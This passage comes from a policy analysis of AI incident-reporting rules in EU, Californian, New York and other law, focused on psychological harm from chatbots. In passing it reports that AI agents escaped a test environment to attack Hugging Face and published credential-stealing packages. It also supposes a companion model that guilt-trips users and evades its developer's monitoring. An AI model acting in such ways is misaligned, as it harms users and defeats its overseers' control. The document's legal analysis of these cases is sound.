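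Article 73 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because it is in Chapter IX and the legislators did not mention it when they explained the delay. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under it, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which was postponed along with the technical requirements. Until those rules apply, probably nobody has to report. The postponement of Section 1 also makes it hard for an authority to argue that a hiring tool is plainly on the high-risk list already and that only the technical requirements have to wait.

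If a company lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date, that system and later copies of the same design will remain exempt until the design changes significantly. AI companies update their products often, so a chatbot may not stay exempt for long.

The guidance is also late, since the Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) is dated 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026, so its views on psychological disease and large-scale breaches remain provisional.

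The final guidance could differ from the draft. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the Commission for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. They want the guidance to cover cumulative effects. Their examples involve AI systems that affect one another, such as trading algorithms, but covering cumulative effects could also help with harm that builds up across a chatbot's users.

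### Reports on models with systemic risk

Article 55(1)(c) matters much more for chatbots, because it applies to a model regardless of what people use it for. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model must keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

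The reporting duty relies on a definition of a serious incident that legislators wrote before the Act covered models. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Institute for Law & AI, October 2026) that the Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added the rules on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition.

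Two non-binding documents partly fill the gap. The first is the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, which count serious cybersecurity breaches, such as an attacker copying a model's parameters, as serious incidents (paragraph 103). The second is the Code of Practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. A company that has not signed it still has the duty in Article 55(1)(c) but can comply in another way.

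Measure 9.3 of the Code, which sets the reporting deadlines for signatories, gives them 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, explicitly including mental health. The reporting template that the Commission published in November 2025 also names both mental and physical health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The other deadlines are close to those in Article 73. Signatories have 15 days to report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations or serious harm to property or the environment, 10 days for a death, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Widespread infringements have no shorter deadline, so a fundamental-rights breach that affected people throughout the EU would normally have the 15-day limit.

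After its first report, a company sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These regular updates would suit a continuing harm fairly well, but they start only after an incident has triggered the first report. It is also hard to say when dependence among two million people would count as resolved.

The rules now clearly cover the man with the psychotic illness, if his chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk. His case can still go unreported because company A made only the model and company B made the app. Company B holds his conversations, but its app is not a high-risk system and it provides no model, so neither Article 73 nor Article 55(1)(c) requires it to report. Company A has a duty to report but may never hear of him unless B, his family or a journalist gets in touch. This problem largely disappears when A runs the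 chatbot itself.

Outsiders also have few ways to tell the AI Office that a report is missing. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build on a model, such as B, have a separate channel for those complaints, and the model provider's employees and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, but the man's family could use neither.

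### Whether the duty already covers harmful manipulation

Bastians and Herbosch argue that Article 55(1)(c) may cover more than its wording suggests. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. "Property" in the definition in Article 3(49) appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. Read literally, the definition would not make the attack reportable.

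Yet the Commission treats serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. According to an analysis published by the Institute for Law & AI, this makes sense because the duty is meant to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks that companies know more about than it does, and a literal reading would defeat that purpose. The EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's objectives and context as well as its words. The drafters of the Code call purposive interpretation "particularly important" because AI develops so fast.

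The Code requires signatories to assess and manage four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation (roughly, distorting the beliefs or behaviour of many people). If the duty's purpose implies that it covers cyberattacks, it might cover the other risks too. Bastians and Herbosch want providers to report when one of these risks materialises or materially increases. They write that the current text "could" already cover such cases, and they ask the AI Office to settle the point in new guidelines.

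Interpreting EU law by its purpose is a standard method. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of another part of the Code, uses it together with the ordinary meaning of the words and their context. The context also gives the argument some support, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk to include negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and the manipulation of fifty million people could be such an effect.

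The phrase "the society as a whole" can also support the opposite conclusion, because legislators used it in Article 3(65) but left it out of the closed list in Article 3(49). This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, since they drafted that list with AI systems in mind and may not have thought about models.

Measure 9.3 adds cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable harms but not manipulation. This omission is harder to explain, because the measure deals specifically with models and is part of a document that names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The drafters may have thought the list already covered the worst results of the other risks, since a biological attack, for example, would kill people. But manipulation can succeed without causing any harm on the list.

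Fines are a further difficulty for the purposive argument, because EU law requires a rule backed by penalties to be clear enough for companies to know what they must do. A company that had not reported a shift in its users' political beliefs could point out that neither the definition nor Measure 9.3 mentions one. The argument is therefore a poor basis for fining a company under the present guidelines, though it gives the AI Office a good reason to rewrite them.

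Companies do not seem to read the duty broadly. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but, according to the Institute for Law & AI, did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A company that does not report attempted credential theft is unlikely to report that its users have become more attached to its chatbot.

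Even if the purposive argument succeeded, it would cover some of the three cases better than others. The shift in opinions on immigration might count as harmful manipulation if the chatbot had misled people, but it would be a poor fit if the chatbot had persuaded them with accurate facts. Mass dependence would count only if the chatbot had caused it through manipulation.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

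The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI systems offers another way to make manipulation reportable, without a broad reading of the definition. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

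The European Parliament and Council say that the practices banned by Article 5 "violate certain fundamental rights". Breaking the ban therefore very likely breaches an obligation that protects fundamental rights, which is outcome (c) in the definition of a serious incident. Large-scale manipulation by a chatbot would also meet the Commission's other test. The developer of a model with systemic risk would then have 15 days to report it under Measure 9.3, even if no user had a diagnosis.

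A breach is difficult to prove. Suppose a companion chatbot makes users feel guilty whenever they try to log off, and many of them stay for hours and stop seeing their friends. They would not otherwise have decided to stay, and months of isolation could be significant harm. But if the company trained the chatbot only to hold people's attention, and the chatbot learned by itself to make them feel guilty, the company could deny that the technique was purposefully manipulative.

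It would also be hard to show that the technique changed what users did. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, people's views and actions did not change significantly more when the model used manipulative tactics more often. So a developer that found such tactics in its records would still not know whether it had anything to report.

The ban fits the political case even less well. It concerns distorted behaviour, so a change of opinion would not be enough until people acted on it, for example by voting differently. Someone would then have to argue that voting differently was a significant harm, and few authorities would want to rule on that.

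Loss of dignity has been easier to bring under Article 5 since the Omnibus. The new rules ban AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council justify the ban by the harm to victims' dignity and autonomy and by lasting psychological harm. Nobody has to prove that the system distorted anyone's behaviour. An application like the one the pupils in Almendralejo used would probably break this ban. But it would not be a high-risk system, so an incident report would be due only if it ran on a model with systemic risk, and only from that model's developer.

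A developer that reported a breach of Article 5 by its own chatbot would be describing conduct that carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it would be difficult to report unlawful manipulation without giving the AI Office evidence of it. A developer would have less to lose by reporting that another company's app had manipulated people, though that company is also its customer.

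## What must be reported under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The definition is much narrower than the EU's. If a chatbot helped cause one user's psychotic illness, its developer would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office, but would not have to tell any of the three states. It would probably not have to tell the states about 51 suicides linked to the chatbot either.

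### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California's wording is in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created. The New York law is called the RAISE Act and the Illinois law SB 315. The definition has four categories:

| What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (its numerical parameters) without authorisation | "death or bodily injury" |
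| A catastrophic risk materialises | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| The developer loses control of a model | "death or bodily injury" |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The fourth category does not apply if the model deceives its developer during a test designed to make it do so.

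The second category depends on a further definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. That harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
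- acts without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes some risks from this definition, including those from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

Only a "frontier developer" has to report, meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In the companion app example, company A would have to report if its model used more than 10^26 operations, but company B would not, because it has trained no such model. The duty applies regardless of a developer's revenue, but only developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish safety frameworks and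 send the state summaries of risks from internal use.

### Deadlines and contents

California's law took effect in January 2026. Under Section 22757.13 (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury", the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

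The report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to say how many people were affected. It may amend the report if it learns more but, unlike signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, does not have to send regular updates.

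According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of developers from 2028. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Arnold and Llerena write that the existing state laws require incident reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

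California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The family of the man whose delusions the companion app encouraged could therefore write to the Office of Emergency Services, although they could not use the AI Office's complaints tool. But the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review reports from the public, only those from developers. It would have good reason to ignore the family's report, because the man's illness does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

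Californians cannot obtain these reports through the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of them every year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Whether a mental injury is an injury

The California Legislature used three phrases for injury without defining them. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control are reportable if they cause "bodily injury", a catastrophic risk involves "serious injury", and the 24-hour deadline depends on "serious physical injury".

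Bodily injury most naturally means damage to the body. It would include a wound that a user inflicted on herself out of despair, but not a delusion, depression or emotional dependence on a chatbot, however severe.

"Serious injury" is less clear. Courts often presume that different words in the same statute have different meanings. The legislature wrote "bodily" and "physical" elsewhere, so "serious injury" without either word could include serious mental injury. On that reading, psychotic breakdowns in 51 people would exceed the threshold.

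But the phrase comes directly after "the death of", and the conduct that must cause the injury includes murder, assault and help with chemical weapons. The legislature's examples of catastrophic risk, in the findings at the start of the law, are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Nothing there suggests legislators were thinking about mental illness, so a court would probably require a physical injury. The choice of reading would rarely matter, though, because a case of mass mental injury would usually fail to meet other parts of the definition.

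The other two cases from the discussion of EU law are further from qualifying, because neither involves serious injury on either reading. In one, two million people depend on a chatbot but have no illness. In the other, fifty million people's opinions on immigration have moved by two points.

### Fifty-one suicides

If people have died, nobody needs to settle what counts as an injury. Suppose a developer updates its chatbot, and the new version reinforces the despair of suicidal users instead of directing them to help. In the ten days before the company withdraws the update, 51 of these users kill themselves. Suppose also that the evidence leaves little doubt that the chatbot contributed to every death, though in reality this would be very hard to establish.

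The number of deaths meets the threshold of "more than 50", but the deaths must also arise from a single incident. The company could argue that there were 51 incidents, because these people died in different places after separate conversations. The state could reply that the faulty update was the single incident. That reply is reasonable here, but it would be much weaker if the company had changed nothing and the same number of people had died over three years of ordinary use.

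The bigger obstacle is the list of things the model must have done. The chatbot neither helped anyone make a weapon nor evaded anyone's control. That leaves conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The chatbot probably acted without meaningful human oversight, because no employee was supervising the conversations. But deliberately encouraging a suicide is a separate felony from murder under section 401 of California's Penal Code, and the legislature did not list it.

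A court might treat an extreme case as murder, such as tricking a confused person into a fatal act. A chatbot that agreed with a user's hopeless remarks would be hard to describe that way. If the chatbot had mainly supplied facts available on an ordinary website, the developer could also rely on the exclusion for publicly available information.

The third category, loss of control, is a closer match because one death is enough, but it probably doesn't cover the example. The law does not define loss of control, so a grieving family might argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that encourages suicide despite its training. The company in the example, however, could withdraw its update at any time, and did. Counting every answer a developer did not want as a loss of control would also bring nearly all of a chatbot's mistakes into the category.

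The developer would therefore have a strong argument that it did not have to report the 51 deaths, though even one of them could be reportable in the EU.

### Manipulation

Two parts of the definition come close to covering manipulation. One is theft, including "theft by false pretense", in which the thief obtains property by lying. If a companion chatbot invented emergencies and persuaded 11 million lonely users to send it $100 each, the developer might have to report the $1.1 billion loss, provided that it arose from a single incident and no human was meaningfully supervising the chatbot. If the chatbot used the same lies to keep those users talking all night, they would lose no money and the developer would have nothing to report.

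The other is the fourth category, which covers deception only when a model deceives its developer. A model that misled fifty million users about immigration would fall outside it. Suppose a companion model learned to make users feel guilty for leaving and to phrase its messages so that the company's monitoring software did not flag them. Evading the monitoring might be reportable, if it showed that the model was more likely to evade human control and cause a catastrophe. The report would cover that evasion, and the developer could leave out how many users had felt guilty.

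### Why the laws are so narrow

The definition is narrow partly because an earlier, stricter bill failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, build an emergency shutdown and accept clearer legal liability for harm. Several of the largest developers strongly opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, which requires transparency instead of imposing regulatory control. SB 53 also became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

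In 2024, Newsom also convened a group of AI experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. One of its principles is that reporting systems for adverse events allow governments to monitor AI's effects after release. The California Legislature repeated this principle almost word for word in its findings for SB 53. Psychological harm to users occurs after release, so the principle would support a much broader reporting duty than the one legislators wrote.

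Legislators narrowed the experts' idea because they were writing a law about catastrophes. The law's findings cite the experts' report as saying that advances in AI could create catastrophic risks, and state that the law "aims to address" those risks. The experts had also suggested something narrower, which CalMatters summarized as considering a system to inform the government when companies develop AI with dangerous capabilities. Such a system would inform officials about what a model can do, but not about how it is affecting its users.

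Legislators also wanted to keep the burden on companies low. According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill had a revenue threshold of $100 million, which would spare smaller startups some of the duties. The enacted law set the threshold at $500 million.

Legislators limited the number of companies with the heavier duties because they were concerned about burdens. That concern is a weaker reason to limit which incidents companies must report, since a report takes only a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light requirement could cover a wider range of harms, and that legislators could keep narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They add that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, governments will learn little they did not already know.

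That last argument is stronger for psychological harm than for the disasters in SB 53. Even without a report from the developer, the government would hear about a biological weapon that killed 51 people. But if 51 people in different parts of the country killed themselves after talking to the same chatbot, each family and coroner would know about one death. The developer might be the only organisation with records that could connect the deaths.

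*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. California lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose information about it, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Such evidence would be useful on psychological harm from chatbots, most of which researchers understand poorly, but under the present definition the state will collect almost none.

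### The 2026 proposals to widen the definition

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so only the fourth category of critical safety incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all of that category's conditions, especially the requirement to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

They object to reporting duties that depend on facts that often emerge only from an investigation, such as whether a model was being deceptive. The same problem arises with psychological harm. A developer that learns of a user's suicide cannot know at first whether its chatbot contributed, and if it has to report only once it knows, it has a reason not to investigate.

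Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on how much the government or the public would learn about risk from a report. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events and failures of safety measures. They want agencies to have limited power to adjust the rules, because the events worth reporting will change. They also suggest periodic reports for non-urgent matters, and a brief first notice, with details later, when a full report would interfere with containing an incident. Their examples concern cyberattacks, biological risks and unreleased models, but evidence that a new model makes delusions worse would also fit their test well, since it would be unexpected and would show that a safeguard had failed.

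On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California ordered a review of the state's AI safety law. His *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes. He asked the agency to consider a definition for incident reporting that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. He did not ask it to consider psychological harm, although he mentioned children's online safety as a subject of other California laws.

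The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. His announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting among the recommendations, along with a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The agency would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

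The report deals only with catastrophic risk and, as CalMatters notes, does not explore ways to protect people from other harms, such as discrimination, job losses and threats to children's mental health. The report's coauthors argue that once the state has accredited auditors to test models for catastrophic risk, testing them for other harms will be easier. That may be true of harms that show up in a test, but auditors would help less with dependence, which can take months to develop in people they never meet.

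None of these recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting".

If legislators follow the order's suggestion, developers will have to report some losses of control that injure nobody. That would weaken one argument for leaving out psychological harm, which is that critical safety incidents nearly always involve death, bodily injury or enormous financial loss. Legislators could still argue that psychological harm belongs in other statutes, such as California's laws on companion chatbots.

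### Federal rules and state laws

Three federal agencies moved in the same direction as California in October 2026, when they published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and the agencies also want to hear about near misses. An agent that fills in a real government form instead of a practice one could therefore be worth reporting. The guidance would not cover a chatbot that deepens a user's delusions in an ordinary conversation, because the chatbot has not compromised any controls.

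Federal law could also replace the state duties. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Anthropic has since shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, but describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

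In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon, because voters are angry about AI and the votes to override would be hard to find. He is campaigning for the California plan, so he has an interest in this prediction.

For psychological harm, the wording of any federal override would matter more than its date. If Congress barred only state rules about catastrophic risk, California could still require developers to report mass dependence or worsening delusions. If Congress barred every state rule on AI incident reports, states could lose the power to add these harms to their reporting laws before any state had used it.

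Under section 22757.13, California's Office of Emergency Services can approve federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's and that also address catastrophic risk. A developer could then meet California's reporting duty by choosing to follow the approved federal rules.

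## Reporting rules written for chatbots and mental health

From July 2027, another California AI law will require companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Oregon and Washington will require companies to publish a similar number. These laws do not require a company to report how many people its chatbot harmed, or that one of them has died.

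### California's annual report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. The bill defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, as well as video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health.

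SB 243 covers companies that California's frontier AI law does not. In the companion app example, company B is an operator whatever its size, because it runs the app. Company A is not an operator if it only supplies the model, but it may become one if it runs its own chatbot. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the definition would include general-purpose chatbots, and asked whether a chatbot that helps someone rehearse a job interview is meeting a social need. The final text leaves this unclear, but its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company cannot avoid the law merely by leaving the word "companion" out of its advertising.

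From 1 July 2027, each operator must send an annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The report contains:

- the number of crisis referral notifications the operator issued in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts;
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users.

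When a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, operators must already issue a crisis referral notification, which directs the user to a service such as a suicide hotline. The Office must post data from the reports on its website. The first reports should include a figure for 2026.

The referral count is the only number in the report. Under the law, the report "shall include only the information listed", so an operator that wanted to disclose its number of users would have to do so elsewhere.

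It is also unclear who would enforce the reporting duty. People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a missing report rarely injures anyone in particular. The law gives the Office no power to fine an operator. Public prosecutors might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices instead.

### The figures that legislators dropped

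An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful data. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) analyzes the bill as it stood in July 2025. That version would have required operators to report each year how many times they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how many times a chatbot "brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user". It would also have required regular outside audits.

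By 4 September, legislators had replaced both figures with the count of referrals and removed the audits, as the California Legislature's next analysis shows. Neither analysis explains why. TechNet and other trade groups had argued that annual reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. Cost better explains why legislators dropped the audits than why they dropped the first figure, because an operator already has to detect suicidal thoughts to make a referral.

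Only the second figure concerned the chatbot's own behaviour. It would have needed a better definition, since a chatbot that gently asked whether a user was thinking about suicide would have counted the same as one that suggested suicide. With a revised version that separated these cases, the Office could have learned something about how often chatbots make things worse.

The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". They do not have to report what they measure.

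### What a count of referrals shows

A count of referrals shows how often a safeguard operated. It can rise while the number of people in danger falls. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 100,000 conversations in one year, and the operator's software detects 60% of them. The next year there are 90,000 such conversations, and better software detects 90%:

- first year: 100,000 × 0.60 = 60,000 referrals;
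- second year: 90,000 × 0.90 = 81,000 referrals.

The count has risen by 35% although suicidal conversations have become 10% less common. A newspaper that reported the rise as a worsening crisis would be wrong, but readers could not detect the mistake from the operator's report.

False alarms can make the count even harder to interpret. Suppose an app has ten million conversations, 5,000 of which contain real suicidal thoughts. Its software detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The app would make about 4,500 correct referrals and about 10,000 mistaken ones, so more than two-thirds of the referrals in its annual report would be mistakes. Accepting that many false alarms may still be sensible, because an unnecessary hotline number does little harm and a missed case could be fatal.

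The count is also of notifications rather than people, and one person can receive many. OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent implies 1.2 million users. A chatbot that sent 1.2 million referrals a week would report about 62 million in a year. That total could come from 1.2 million people who remained suicidal all year or from 62 million people who were each suicidal for one week. The second group would be more than 50 times larger, but the people in the first would probably need much more help.

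If someone received ten referrals and then died by suicide, the report would count all ten referrals but omit the death. The count would also miss a user whose suicidal thoughts the software failed to detect, even if the chatbot had encouraged those thoughts. Delusions, dependence and changed political beliefs are left out too, unless the user mentions suicide or self-harm.

The figures may still help the Office find operators whose safeguards barely work. If an app with ten million users reported 40 referrals in a year, its software would probably be missing nearly everyone in crisis. The Office would need to get user numbers from another source, though. Operators may also worry that a high count will make their product look dangerous to the public, which would give them a reason to make their software less sensitive.

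### Adam's Law

California added a much more detailed law in September 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

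The full text of Adam's Law, on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to assess harms to children that include "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". An operator might argue that "reasonable child" excludes harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer. That would be a serious gap, because such children are probably the most likely to be harmed.

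Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or using excessive flattery. By default, a child can use an operator's companion chatbots for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

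If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or do both. Notifying a parent is not an option if it would risk serious harm to the child.

If the operator knows that a child "has died or engaged in serious self-harm based on" conversations with its chatbot, it must also notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This part of Adam's Law does not require it to notify the state, so a company that knows its chatbot contributed to a child's death could comply without telling any public authority.

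The law contains two incident reporting mechanisms, but in both the reports come from outside the company. Operators must give third parties a way to report child safety incidents to them. By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must also set up a way for consumers to complain to the state about companion chatbots. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists a "requirement to implement an incident reporting mechanism, overseen by the Attorney General". Readers could easily mistake this for a duty on companies to report incidents to the state.

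The complaints system could still fill part of the gap. It is not limited to complaints about children, so the family of the man with the psychotic illness could use it if they lived in California. If many families complained about the same app, the Attorney General might notice the pattern. But families would need to know that their relative had used a chatbot, and they often find out late or never.

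Operators must send the Attorney General one kind of report, a summary of each independent child safety audit. Existing operators must arrange the first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The summaries will describe whether an operator has adequate safeguards and where it has departed from the law's requirements. An auditor could find that a company had followed every procedure and still not learn how many children had become more depressed.

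The Attorney General can request the full audit report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General publish an annual report on trends in the audits and let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. The enacted text contains neither provision.

Adam's Law also makes no use of the share of children who reach its two-hour limit each day. Operators could probably calculate this share with little extra work, since enforcing the limit already requires them to record how long each child spends with their chatbots. It would be a crude sign of dependence, because a child can use a chatbot heavily without being harmed. But the state could compare this rate from year to year, which is difficult with a count of referrals.

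### New York and the other states

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, before any of the others described here. An operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). It must also tell users that the companion is an AI. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law has no section on reporting to the state.

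Twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users in crisis to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a stronger response to users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot should respond when someone remains suicidal after a referral.

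At least two of these states besides California require operators to disclose figures. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires an operator to publish its yearly number of crisis referrals and the details of its protocol on a public website. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar rule, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the enacted law includes it. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

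Oregon's bill originally required operators to report to the Oregon Health Authority, but the Legislative Assembly's amended version replaced this with reporting on a public website. Publication lets journalists and researchers see the figures immediately, but no agency has the job of collecting or checking them, or of asking why, say, one company's number doubled. A duty to publish can also face free-speech challenges.

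The three states' numbers will not be comparable, even for the same chatbot. Washington requires operators to look for signs of eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, so they will probably issue more referrals. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, in part by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. California's law applies based on what a chatbot is capable of, so it could cover a general-purpose chatbot that Oregon's law does not.

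The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required companies to disclose more. Suppliers of companion chatbots would have had to assess how well their safety protocols worked and publish the results, along with estimates of user engagement. A protocol's success rate would be more informative than the number of times it operated, because it could show how many people the protocol failed. But the bill had stalled by March 2026, when *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed it as inactive.

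### China's rules

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 went further on intervention than the American laws. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

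The draft would also have required services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to complete a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial regulator. This resembles risk documentation more than an incident report. The rules now in force may differ in their details, so the draft is a guide to the regulator's approach rather than to current Chinese law.

Assessing every user's dependence on chatbots would produce data that California's law does not require operators to collect. It would also mean monitoring the emotional state of every user, most of whom are in no danger. Where a government has wide access to companies' data, this monitoring might reasonably lead people to stop confiding in a chatbot.

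| Rule | Reporting | Intervention with the user | Disclosure to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
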